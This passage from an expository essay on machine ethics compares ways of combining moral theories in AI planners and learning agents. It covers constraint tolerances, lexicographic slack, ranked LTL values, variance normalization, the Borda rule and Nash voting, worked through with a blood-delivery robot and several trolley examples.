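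Published results do not show how often this would happen. Nashed and colleagues report which kind of policy was best at each tolerance in the lane-merging experiment, but not which other policies passed. Some combinations can still be settled from their results. If one encoding is unrealizable at its tolerance, any conjunction that includes it is also unrealizable. With a utilitarian tolerance of 4 and a Golden Rule tolerance of 1, always driving on is the best policy under each test, so it passes both.

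It is still unclear what most other combinations permit. With a utilitarian tolerance of 1, the best policy always lets the other car in, and with a Golden Rule tolerance of 0.2, it does so only in some states. This mixed policy suggests that the Golden Rule bans driving on in those states. It doesn't show whether the Golden Rule bans giving way in the other states, because the planner would drive on there anyway to save time. A designer would need the lists of banned actions to find out what the two theories jointly permit.

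The experiment comes closest to a stack when the veil covers both a car's lane and whether the car is moving. This combined veil requires every comparison that the two separate veils require, plus comparisons between cars that differ in both respects. It needs a slightly higher tolerance than either separate veil to have a solution.

### Stopping for review or loosening the tests

If a system is unrealizable, Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications and, if it seems safe, to augment the decision-making model or adjust the ethical context. For example, if the robot's model contained only *Cross* and *Detour*, a bell at the gate could let the developer add *Ask* as an action.

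Stopping for human review is a weaker answer when no policy satisfies a conjunction of theories than when none satisfies a single theory. With a single theory, the designer learns that nothing the robot can do is acceptable by that theory's standard. With a conjunction, she may learn only that her theories disagree, which is why she needed a procedure. Stopping also leaves the blood where it is while the reviewers deliberate, and the harm-based theory might score that below even *Detour*. A designer who wants to allow for review should include waiting among the robot's actions, so that each theory can score it too.

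The planner could instead look for the smallest relaxation that restores a solution. If ε_i is the extra tolerance for theory i and w_i is the price of each unit of it, the problem becomes:

minimize Σ_i w_i ε_i, subject to shortfall_i(π) ≤ τ_i + ε_i and ε_i ≥ 0, for every theory i

If tolerance starts at zero in the blood delivery, *Cross* needs 10 extra points for duty, *Detour* needs 10 for harm, and *Ask* needs 2 for harm and 1 for duty. When points of duty and harm count equally, *Ask* needs the least extra tolerance, with a total of 3. This holds as long as a point of duty counts for between 2/9 of a point of harm and 8 points of harm. Below that range the robot crosses, and above it the robot takes the detour.

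When both tolerances start at zero, this is the same calculation as maximizing a weighted sum of the two theories' scores. Requiring a plan to satisfy both theories avoids setting an exchange rate between them only when such a plan exists. The same problem arises in the three-driver case, where raising the Golden Rule's tolerance by 1 permits driving on, and raising the utilitarian tolerance by 0.5 permits giving way. The 0.5 increase isn't necessarily the smaller concession, because the two tolerances measure different things.

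A designer could try to avoid weighting the theories' relaxations by minimizing the largest relaxation that any theory needs, but this still treats one point of harm as equal to one point of duty. If the robot may randomize, it mixes *Ask* with *Cross* and enters the garden without permission on one trip in eleven. Each theory then has a shortfall of about 1.82, whereas *Ask* alone has a shortfall of 2 on harm, but neither theory gives any reason to equalize the shortfalls.

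Nashed and colleagues address a similar problem within a single theory. They suggest normalizing the value functions of different agents if their scales differ, and expressing the tolerance as a fraction between 0 and 1. The same could be done with whole theories. Each theory's scores in the blood delivery span 10 points, so *Ask* needs a tolerance of 0.2 for harm and 0.1 for duty. The smallest common tolerance that restores a solution is 0.2.

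If the list also includes a reckless policy that scores −10 on harm and −100 on duty, the duty scores span 100 points, so the shortfall of 10 for *Cross* becomes only 0.1. The smallest workable tolerance then drops to 0.1, which permits only *Cross*. Adding a policy that nobody would choose therefore sends the robot through the garden without permission.

Relaxing a constraint just enough to allow a solution can also remove its entire effect. In the merging problem with added accident risk, raising the tolerance took the Golden Rule encoding directly from no solution to always driving on. An automatic search for the smallest workable tolerance would therefore replace a refusal to drive with the most aggressive policy available.

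### Lexicographic order and slack

A lexicographic order avoids empty intersections by ranking the theories. The planner finds the policies that are best under the top theory, then narrows them using each lower theory in turn. At least one policy always remains, because each step selects the best of those left by the step before. The drawback is that the top theory usually determines the choice alone, since exact ties are rare when scores are fine-grained. The blood robot chooses *Cross* if harm is ranked first and *Detour* if duty is.

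If the designer ranks theories by credence, the robot follows the most likely theory and uses the rest only to break ties. If credence in that theory fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the robot would switch from *Cross* to *Detour*. Under either order, it never chooses *Ask*, a compromise like Susan's split vial.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider a strict ranking too rigid because it rules out taking a minimal risk for a large saving in cost. They work with practical objectives such as travel time, not moral theories, but their method applies to any list of reward functions. They add slack, an amount δ_i by which the planner may fall short of the best value for objective i to do better on lower-ranked objectives. Nashed and colleagues liken their own tolerance to this slack. Unlike a stack of tests, the method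 measures each shortfall from the best value still available at that point in the ranking, so disagreement cannot make the problem unrealizable.

If slack applies to whole policies, the results for the blood delivery are as follows:

| Slack for the top theory | Harm first | Duty first |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Cross | Detour |
| 1 | Cross | Ask |
| 2 | Ask | Ask |
| 10 | Detour | Cross |

At a slack of 2, the order of the theories no longer affects the choice. At 10, the order matters again, but the lower theory determines the choice because every option is within the top theory's slack. A small change in slack can also change the choice abruptly. With harm first, a slack of 1.99 gives *Cross* and a slack of 2 gives *Ask*, which reduces the shortfall on duty from 10 to 1.

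The algorithm of Wray and colleagues applies slack to single actions instead. It starts with all the actions in a state and removes those that are too far below the best for the top objective. It then does the same for the next objective with the actions that remain:

A_{i+1}(s) = {a in A_i(s) : max over a′ in A_i(s) of Q_i(s, a′) − Q_i(s, a) ≤ η_i}

Here A_i(s) is the set of actions still available when the planner reaches objective i, and Q_i(s, a) is the expected discounted value of action a for that objective. The allowance per action is η_i = (1 − γ)δ_i. In the worst case, the agent gives up η_i at every step, for a total loss of η_i + γη_i + γ²η_i + … = η_i/(1 − γ) = δ_i.

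This guarantee is cautious. With a slack of 2 and γ = 0.9, the robot may give up only 0.2 in any one action. If ringing the bell causes 2 points of harm all at once, the planner removes that action and chooses *Cross*, although *Ask* stays within the total slack. Allowing *Ask* would require a slack of 20, which would permit a much larger total loss if the robot faced many such decisions. Wray and colleagues say that designers can relax the bound in practice, but the total loss could then exceed δ.

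The order of objectives can also depend on the state. In one simulation, a car can drive itself on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour, and an attentive driver becomes tired with a probability of 0.1. While the driver is attentive, the car minimizes travel time first, but allows 10 seconds of slack to favor roads where it can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, it minimizes the effort of manual driving first. On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the planner chose direct routes for an attentive driver and longer, self-driven routes for a tired one. The researchers set both orders and the slack. A blood robot could put harm first if the patient is critical and duty first otherwise. Someone would have to decide what counts as critical, and a small change in that threshold could reverse the order.

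When the order depends on the state, the computation is less certain to settle on a solution. The value of a route for an attentive driver depends on what the car will do if the driver becomes tired, and vice versa. Wray and colleagues prove that their algorithm settles on a solution only if the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. They compare the result to an equilibrium in a game where each group of states is a player and no player gains by changing only its own part of the policy.

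They also give an example with four states in which no fixed weights single out the policy that a state-dependent order produces. To stay put in every state, a weighted planner would need a weight of 1/3 on the first objective in two of the states and 2/3 in the other two, and even then it would have to break ties the right way. The example reverses the order between states, so it does not show that weights cannot reproduce a single fixed order. Ordering takes modestly more computing time than weighting. On the New York map, with 3,608 states, the ordered planner took about 16,200 seconds on an ordinary processor and the weighted one about 14,500. Wray and Zilberstein's *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* extends the method to agents that cannot fully observe their state.

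### Planners that rank values and rules

Other planners rank individual values or rules instead of whole theories. In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker write values in linear temporal logic, which can express statements about what happens over time, such as "eventually both children have a toy" or "nobody ever takes a toy from someone else". The values can therefore include both desired outcomes and forbidden acts. The planner sorts these formulas into priority levels and compares plans by which formulas they satisfy at the highest level where they differ. Grandi and colleagues ranked values instead of giving them numerical weights so that many minor values, such as politeness, could never override an important one, such as safety.

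Their example is a childcare robot, Rob, with two children and three values. Subsistence requires each child to have a toy, property forbids taking toys from others, and equality requires the children to have the same number. If Rob has only one toy, he can satisfy either part of subsistence or equality:

| Plan | Subsistence (two formulas) | Property | Equality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Give the toy to Beth | 1 | 1 | 0 |
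| Keep the toy | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Rob gives the toy away when the values are ranked in the order of the columns, but keeps it when Grandi and colleagues swap subsistence and equality. Moving property up or down makes no difference, because both plans respect it. The plan can change only if two conflicting values change their rank relative to each other.

The way a designer writes a value can matter as much as its rank. Subsistence contains one formula for each child, so giving Beth the toy satisfies half of it. If subsistence were instead a single formula requiring both children to have a toy, neither plan would satisfy it. The plans would then tie on subsistence and property, and under the same ranking Rob would keep the toy for the sake of equality.

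Grandi and colleagues define two ways of comparing plans within a level. One counts the satisfied formulas, so giving the toy to Adam ties with giving it to Beth. Under the other, a plan is better only if it satisfies every formula its rival does and at least one more, which makes those two plans incomparable. They deliberately leave open whether someone imposes the values or the agent learns them. They also assume that all agents share one list and that each action's outcome is certain. If outcomes were uncertain, a planner that strictly ranked plans by their chance of satisfying the top value would let a one-in-a-million difference in that chance override every lower value.

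In *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny 2021), the designer writes "ethical rules" that express preferences among ethically charged features of a plan and combine several ethical theories. The rules are translated into soft goals in PDDL, the standard input language for automated planners. A plan may leave a soft goal unmet, usually for a penalty, so the planner can still find a plan when rules conflict. If the planner adds up the penalties, a strict ranking is preserved only when each penalty exceeds the total of all those below it. Penalties of 4, 2 and 1 preserve a ranking of three rules, but penalties of 4, 3 and 2 do not, because breaking the two lower rules together adds up to 5.

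Stojanovski and colleagues chose their order, least harm and then most good, themselves, so that the agent will never do extra harm for the sake of a greater good. Their example has three policies, which they name by colour:

| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The planner minimizes the harm caused minus the harm repaired, plus a small fraction ε of the harm repaired. The ε term keeps the agent from treating harm that it later repairs as though it had never happened. Blue scores 1, green scores 1 + ε and red scores 2, so red comes last even though it does the most good. Red would come first if good ranked above harm.

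Avoiding harm takes strict priority over doing good, so a policy with an expected harm of 1.01 would rank below blue even if it did 100 units of good. Within each category, however, Stojanovski and colleagues weight all values equally and add them up. If the designer listed both a small discourtesy and a serious betrayal as negative values, a planner would count each as one unit of harm. Stojanovski and colleagues leave a hierarchy among the values for future work. Kolker and colleagues rank the theories in their planner to express stakeholders' preferences, and in their insulin example, swapping two ranks is enough to switch the recommendation between waiting and stealing.

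## Adding up verdicts: how theories are put on a common scale

A strict ranking of theories takes no account of the designer's credences. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness does, by choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of scores. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default rule when theories share a scale. Ecoffet and Lehman write it as a reward function for a learning agent, where C_i is the credence in theory i:

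R(s, a, s′) = Σ_i C_i W_i(s, a, s′)

The result is an ordinary MDP with a single reward, so the standard algorithms apply.

In the case of Susan's single vial, the rule gives the sensible answer, which is to split it. At equal credence, splitting the vial has an expected choiceworthiness of 73.5, compared with 50 for giving it all to either patient. Adding the two theories' scores makes sense here because both measure welfare and differ only over whose welfare counts.

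### The choice of units

Harm and duty have no such common unit. At equal credence, the blood robot's choice depends on the numbers the designer happened to use for duty:

| Policy | Duty scores as given | Duty scores ÷ 100 | Duty scores × 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross | −5 | −0.05 | −500 |
| Ask | −1.5 | −1.005 | −51 |
| Detour | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The robot asks in the first column, crosses in the second and takes the detour in the third. Yet all three columns represent the same two theories, since the unit of each theory's scores is arbitrary.

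Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated the problem with a trolley dilemma on a small grid. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can flip a switch to send it towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism, flipping the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, flipping the switch scores −1, because the agent causes that harm, and doing nothing scores 0. The researchers then "boosted" deontology by changing its score for flipping the switch to −10. With X = 5, flipping the switch has the higher weighted sum when the credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2 on the original scale, but only above 0.71 on the boosted one. Their trained agents' choices shifted in the same way.

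Two theories can agree about a case without giving a designer a fixed exchange rate between them. Utilitarians count all gains in well-being equally, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are badly off. Both hold that saving two people in identical circumstances is worth twice as much as saving one, so a designer might treat the value of saving the second person as a shared unit. MacAskill and colleagues show that the resulting exchange rate depends on who is saved. Suppose a drug gives each patient nine more years, and the prioritarian takes the square root of years lived. The prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1 for a patient aged 16 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, for one aged 64. The utilitarian gain is 9 in both cases. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units for the younger patients and about 16.5 for the older ones.

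### Giving theories an equal say

Even without a shared unit, a designer can look for a scale that favours no theory. Lockhart proposed a method, called range normalization, that treats the best option in a decision as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. In the blood delivery, both theories already span 10 points, so the scores keep their proportions, and the robot asks whenever its credence in the harm-based theory is between 1/9 and 9/11.

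Sepielli objected that equalizing the distance between each theory's best and worst options is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the distance between the best option and the average one. He also pointed out that the method cannot be applied when a theory has no best or worst option, as when adding another happy person always makes the world better.

MacAskill and colleagues try to answer the charge of arbitrariness with a principle of "equal say": theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions in general. They argue that range normalization violates this principle. In one example, Sophie has a credence of 0.01 in a theory that forbids all lying and 0.99 in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion lives saved. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If Sophie equalizes the ranges across all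 possible decisions, one lie is as bad as falling from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. Saving her family of four covers one five-billionth of that 20-billion-life scale. Range normalization therefore requires Sophie to tell the truth, and would do so even if her credence in the theory that forbids lying were 0.000001 per cent.

Equalizing the distance from the best option to the average fails in another way. Suppose one theory scores four options 0, 0, 0 and −10, and its mirror image scores them 0, 0, 0 and 10. The best option is 2.5 above the average on the first theory and 7.5 above it on the second. Equalizing these distances would make every gap in the first theory count three times as much as an equal gap in the second.

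The method that MacAskill and colleagues prefer is variance normalization. Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation σ, measures how spread out the scores are. The planner subtracts the mean from each score and divides by σ. In the blood delivery, σ is 4.32 for harm and 4.50 for duty:

| Policy | Harm, normalized | Duty, normalized | Sum at equal credence |
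|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross | 0.93 | −1.41 | −0.24 |
| Ask | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Detour | −1.39 | 0.82 | −0.29 |

The robot now asks whenever the credence in the harm-based theory is between about 0.11 and 0.81. Multiplying the duty scores by 100 has no effect because it also multiplies their σ by 100.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give two formal arguments for using the variance. The first starts from a theory that scores all options the same and so doesn't influence any choice. They measure another theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such uniform theory, treating each theory's scores as the coordinates of a point. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. But they concede that straight-line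 distance isn't obviously the right measure. If distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports equalizing the range, as Lockhart does. If it is the sum of the absolute differences, the argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median option.

Their second argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one more vote decides an election. They ask what a tiny increase in a theory's credence would achieve if we knew nothing about the other credences. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, giving theories equal say requires equalizing the average difference in value between pairs of options. If the size of the improvement by the theory's own standards matters too, equal say requires equal variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find the second version more natural. Variance is also the only method that both arguments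 can support. This is a reasonable case for variance over its rivals, though both arguments rely on definitions that a defender of another method could reject.

A deeper objection is that fairness is owed to people, so giving a theory too little weight doesn't wrong it. Some theories may in fact assign higher stakes to most decisions. MacAskill and colleagues accept the point for theories whose scores can be compared. They use equal say only where there is no fact about how the scores compare, which makes it meaningless to claim that one theory generally assigns higher stakes than another.

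### Theories that only rank

Theories that only rank options have no variance to normalize. MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule for these theories, named after a voting system. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The planner multiplies each score by its credence in that theory and adds up the results.

In one example from the literature, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot if she acquits him. Her credences are 0.35 in a theory that ranks conviction first, then retrial, then acquittal; 0.34 in one that ranks retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction; and 0.31 in one that ranks acquittal first, then retrial, then conviction. If she follows the most likely theory, she convicts a man she believes is innocent. The Borda rule selects the retrial, which every theory ranks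 first or second.

Most specialists in voting prefer methods that always elect an option which beats every other in pairwise contests. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because a rise in credence in a theory can make them switch to an option that theory ranks lower. In their example of a military commander with four options, one such method selects option D. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 5/20, the method switches to option B, although that theory ranks D above B. The Borda rule doesn't have this defect.

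The Borda rule discards information when a theory supplies more than a ranking. In the blood delivery, *Ask* is nearly the best policy on both theories, but it ranks second on both, so its Borda score is always 0. The robot crosses if its credence in the harm-based theory is above 0.5 and takes the detour if it is below. At exactly 0.5, all three policies tie.

A designer may have ranking theories, scoring theories and groups of theories that share a scale, all at once. Ecoffet and Lehman recommend first merging the comparable ones into a single "virtual" theory by expected choiceworthiness. The order of these operations matters, as an example adapted from MacAskill and colleagues shows:

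| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First theory, on its own scale | 4/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Second theory | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Third theory, same scale as the second | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Merging the second and third theories gives scores of 8, 10 and 12, which puts C slightly ahead. Normalizing the merged theory then stretches these small differences until they are as large as the first theory's, and C wins because the merged theory has a combined credence of 5/9. If the second theory's credence falls to zero and the others rise in proportion, A wins with 4/7. So the designer gets the option the second theory ranks highest by ceasing to believe in that theory. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively avoid this by normalizing all the theories on a shared scale together and merging everything in a single step, which selects A in both cases. They include theories that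 only rank options in the same sum by giving their Borda scores equal variance too.

### Absolute prohibitions

Suppose the duty-based theory forbids trespass absolutely, and the designer scores *Cross* as minus infinity. The expected choiceworthiness of *Cross* is then minus infinity at any credence in the theory above zero. *Ask* has the same total if there is any chance that the owner's answer is not valid consent, and so does *Detour* if a flooded road could force the robot through the garden. The sum then no longer distinguishes between the policies. Normalization cannot help because the variance is also infinite.

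A very large finite score can have nearly the same effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a theory on which a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories put the same value on saving a life, then a lie is, in expectation, about as bad as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so she should not lie even to save billions of people. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because a theory she almost entirely rejects determines what she should do.

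Variance normalization limits the effect of extreme scores. If the blood robot's designer changes the duty score for *Cross* from −10 to −1,000,000, the credence in the harm-based theory needed for crossing rises only from 0.81 to 0.82. But the change also makes the 1-point gap between *Ask* and *Detour*, which reflects doubtful consent, negligible beside the duty-based theory's σ. The robot then prefers asking to the detour at almost any credence in the harm-based theory.

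An absolutist would also deny that the normalized theory is still hers, since the robot will trespass if it is confident enough in the other theory. Her objection has some mathematical basis, because an interval scale requires continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. MacAskill and colleagues note that Kant's ethics violates this condition. Kolker and colleagues leave an absolutist theory out of the sum and rank it against utilitarianism instead.

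### One decision or all decisions

A planner can normalize over the options in the current decision, which philosophers call narrow normalization, or over all the decisions it might face, which they call broad normalization.

When there are only two options, narrow normalization oddly ignores how much a theory says is at stake. If a theory's scores differ by d, each is d/2 from the mean, so σ = d/2 and the normalized gap is d/σ = 2, whatever the size of d. With equal credence, a theory on which the choice is between a pinprick and nothing has as much influence as one on which a million lives depend on the choice. The planner just adds up the credences on each side.

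Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that this makes every narrow method produce cyclic choices in some cases. Suppose the planner has credence 0.4 in a theory that ranks C first, then B, then A; 0.3 in one that ranks A, C, B; and 0.3 in one that ranks B, A, C. It chooses B over A, because theories with a combined credence of 0.7 favor B. It also chooses C over B, with 0.7 in favor, and A over C, with 0.6. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version partly for this reason. In that version, some decisions can matter more than others on a given theory.

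The broad version needs a probability for every decision the agent might ever face, and nobody has those probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version because people can use it, though two of them also wrote the paper that defends the broad version.

Both versions require deciding what counts as one option. In another of the book's cases, counting flipping a lever to the left and flipping it to the right as two options changes the Borda winner from flipping the lever to doing nothing. The remedy is to give each option a weight, called a measure, and to divide that weight when the option splits. Without it, adding a second detour identical to the first would raise the upper limit for asking in the blood delivery from 0.81 to 0.83.

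### Variance voting over a sequence of choices

For a planner that acts step by step, the philosophers' formula is incomplete, because it does not specify which scores to take the variance of, or over which states. Ecoffet and Lehman use Q_i(s, a), the expected total on theory i from action a onward under the compromise policy. They compute the variance of these values across the k actions in each state and average it over the states that the agent visits:

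σ_i² = E_{s∼S} [ (1/k) Σ_a (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))² ]

Here μ_i(s) is the mean of Q_i over the actions in state s, and S is the distribution of states under the policy. The agent then takes the action with the largest credence-weighted sum of normalized values:

π(s) = arg max_a Σ_i C_i (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + ε)

The small constant ε, set to 10⁻⁶ in the experiments, prevents division by zero when a theory rates all actions equally in every state. Ecoffet and Lehman call the method variance voting.

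The average over states can be derived by giving each theory the same voting budget for a whole episode. A theory's votes must be a rescaled version of its Q-values, and each vote uses up an amount of the budget equal to its square. The largest votes the budget allows are then the normalized values above. The derivation treats the sequence of states as fixed in advance, which is a strong assumption because the votes determine where the agent goes.

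Averaging over states preserves differences in stakes that are lost when each state is normalized separately. In training, Ecoffet and Lehman drew X, the number of people on the track, uniformly from 1 to 10. If the switch is the only decision in an episode, σ is about 2.60 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The agent flips the switch when its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.84 for X = 2, above 0.57 for X = 5 and above 0.37 for X = 10. If each X were normalized separately, the threshold would always be 0.5.

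Averaging also gives a theory that seldom distinguishes between actions more influence in the few states where it does. Suppose one theory has a gap of 1 between two actions in every state, and another has the same gap in only one state out of a hundred. After normalization, the gap is 2 for the first theory and 20 for the second. A designer may want this for a duty that rarely comes up, but a theory can then gain influence over one decision because it scores the actions equally in the others.

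The formula gives every action the same weight, 1/k, so it omits the measure that MacAskill and colleagues added. On a grid where the agent can move in four directions and stays in place when it walks into a wall, an agent in a corner has two actions that leave it where it is, so staying is counted twice.

### How the agent learns the values

Standard Q-learning, a common method for learning action values by trial and error, doesn't work here. It updates the estimate for an action towards

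y_i = W_i(s, a, s′) + γ_i max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′)

Taking the maximum assumes that the next action will be the best one under theory i, but the next action depends on all the theories. Researchers in multi-agent learning call this error the illusion of control.

Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate it with a trolley problem in which the agent can save the people on the track by pushing a large man in front of the trolley, but must first lie to a guard who protects him. Deontology treats the lie as wrong and the push as much worse. Suppose five people are on the track and deontology will win the vote against pushing. Under Q-learning, the utilitarian value is −1 for lying and −5 for not lying, because the value of lying is calculated as if the push were certain to follow. Utilitarianism therefore votes strongly for the lie. The agent lies but does not push, and the five people are harmed anyway. This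 outcome is worse than doing nothing according to deontology, and no better according to utilitarianism. In the experiment, Q-learning produced this outcome for many combinations of credence and X.

Variance-SARSA, their alternative, replaces the maximum with the action a′ that the compromise policy takes:

y_i = W_i(s, a, s′) + γ_i Q_i(s′, a′)

In the example, the utilitarian value of lying is now −5, the same as for not lying, so only deontology counts against lying. Lying without pushing became rare, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the remaining cases to unstable training.

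At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws random credences. At each step the agent takes either the winning action or, with a probability that falls from 0.1 to 0, a random one. One neural network per theory learns the Q-values and another learns σ_i². Both kinds of network receive the credences as input, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining. The variances depend on the credences because the credences affect the policy, which affects the states the agent visits.

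If the variances settle, variance voting amounts to maximizing one weighted reward, with weights C_i/σ_i, and the learning converges. But they need not settle. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two theories at credence 0.5 and a first choice between a₀ and a₁. The first theory values them at 0 and 100, and the second at 100 and 0. After a₀ the agent reaches a state where the second theory has more at stake:

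| If the agent takes a₀ | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Variance at the first choice | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Variance at the next state | 4 | 100 |
| Average, σ² | 1,252 | 1,300 |

The second theory's preferred action won, but the theory's larger variance now reduces its weight, and a₁ wins the vote by about 0.026. After a₁ the agent reaches a state where the numbers are reversed, so the first theory loses weight and a₀ wins again. The policy alternates between the two actions forever. A policy that chose each action half the time would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm, Variance-PG, that they expect to find such policies, but they did not test it. The variances did converge in their experiments, but these used small grids and a single training run for each variant.

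### An option that nobody wants

Variance voting never chooses an action if another is at least as good on every theory and better on some. This is the Pareto condition. By Arrow's theorem, a result about voting systems, the method must then sometimes violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ecoffet and Lehman show how by adding a "doomsday" action to the trolley problem:

| Theory | Flip the switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
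|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank doomsday last, and the trained agent never chose it. But when doomsday was available, the agent did nothing in many situations where it had previously flipped the switch.

A calculation for a single state with X = 5 shows why. Without doomsday there are two options, and the agent flips the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.50. With doomsday, σ rises to 140.0 for utilitarianism and 4.50 for deontology. The utilitarian gap between flipping the switch and doing nothing shrinks to 4/140.0 = 0.029, while the deontological gap is 1/4.50 = 0.222. The agent now flips the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.222/(0.029 + 0.222), or about 0.89. Averaging over X from 1 to 10 does little to prevent this, as the threshold still rises from 0.57 to 0.89.

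The lower doomsday's utilitarian score, the less influence utilitarianism has on the decision about the switch. If doomsday scored −3,000 instead of −300, the single-state threshold would be 0.99. A robot that acquires a dangerous new ability could therefore change its behaviour in ordinary situations, even though every theory rules out ever using that ability. Range normalization is barely better, with a threshold of 0.88. The Borda rule has the same weakness. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager using the Borda rule to choose between three job applicants hires C, but if A withdraws, he hires B.

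The obvious repair is to delete any option that is worse than another on every theory before computing the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favors doomsday would bring that option back, even with a tiny credence. They suggest counting only the actions that the current policy takes, but leave this for future work. Broad normalization would keep the scale from shifting when doomsday became available, since the prior would already include it. The switch would then depend on how likely the designer thought such options were.

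Methods of this kind cannot be completely repaired. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a researcher who worked on normalization with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, states that no normalization can satisfy both Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives unless one theory dictates the outcome. This holds even if each theory's scale can depend on the other theories and the credences assigned to them.

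*Accounting for Context* (2026) changes another part of the calculation by letting credences vary with the context of a decision. It proves that, for a broad class of rules, this can violate even a weak form of Pareto. This can happen when the context shifts credence from one option to the next. Suppose one theory scores two actions 5 and 6, and another scores them 1 and 2. If the agent judges the first action by the first theory and the second action by the second theory, the first action wins 5 to 2, though both theories rank it lower.

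Ecoffet and Lehman also consider dropping the assumption that theories are incomparable. Human experts could supply scores on a common scale, or they could say what an uncertain agent should do in various cases, and a program could infer the scale from their answers. If the raw trolley scores were already on such a scale, the threshold for X = 5 would be 0.2 with or without doomsday. But the experts would have to decide how much harm is as bad as breaking a duty, which is the question normalization was supposed to avoid.

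## Letting theories vote

In variance voting, a theory's votes must be a rescaled copy of its scores. Ecoffet and Lehman also built a system that gives each theory a budget of votes, which it can use in whatever way most increases its own total score. Both systems follow a principle they call proportional say, that a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence, whatever the scale of its scores.

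An election gives everyone the same ballot without measuring on a common scale how much each voter cares. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an electorate in which the fraction of voters who hold a theory equals the credence in it. Every voter has the same budget, and votes use it up at the same rate for everyone. The planner therefore gives each theory the same budget and multiplies its votes by the credence in that theory.

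### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule for three or more options can have every property one would like. Ecoffet and Lehman work with three conditions. The first is that no theory fixed in advance may dictate the outcome. The second, the Pareto condition, is that an action cannot win if every theory prefers another. The third, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that if the agent takes action A when action B is available, adding another action must not make it switch to B. Any deterministic rule that satisfies the Pareto and independence conditions is a dictatorship.

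Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the name of the last condition has two meanings. Writers on social choice usually reserve it for cases in which the options stay the same and the voters' preferences change. The two conditions lead to the same result if the rule depends only on how the theories rank the available options.

Every rule the theorem covers therefore violates at least one of its conditions. Following the most likely theory makes that theory a dictator. The Borda rule and variance voting satisfy Pareto but violate independence, which is why an unused doomsday action could change the decision about the switch. Ecoffet and Lehman speculate that Nash voting, their freer system, satisfies independence but violates Pareto. They offer no proof, but the doomsday action did not change Nash voting's decisions in their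 test. The theorem covers only deterministic rules, so it does not apply to choosing a theory at random, but that method has other problems.

### Nash voting

The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. At each time step, every theory i submits a number v_i(a) for each action a, positive to support the action and negative to oppose it. The agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total:

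a* = arg max_a Σ_i C_i v_i(a)

The program then subtracts the size of the votes from the theory's remaining budget b_i:

b_i ← b_i − Σ_a |v_i(a)|

If a theory's votes would use more than its remaining budget, the program shrinks them to fit, and the theory has no votes for the rest of the episode. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried a quadratic cost, which deducts the square of each vote from the budget.

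Suppose the blood robot makes a single choice between *Cross*, *Ask* and *Detour*. Each theory has a budget of 1 vote, weighted by credence, and the credence in the harm-based theory is 0.6. That theory does best by putting its whole budget on *Cross*, which gives *Cross* a total of 0.6. The duty-based theory can add 0.4 to *Ask* or *Detour*, or it can lower *Cross* to 0.2 while the others stay at 0. Even if it mixes these tactics, *Cross* finishes at least 0.2 ahead, because one unit of votes narrows the gap between two actions by at most one unit. If the credence in the harm-based theory is 0.4 instead, the robot takes the detour for the same reason. Whatever the credences, the robot never asks except in an exact tie.

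So an equal budget doesn't guarantee influence in proportion to credence. A theory with a credence of 0.51 would decide all of a thousand deliveries if each delivery were a separate episode.

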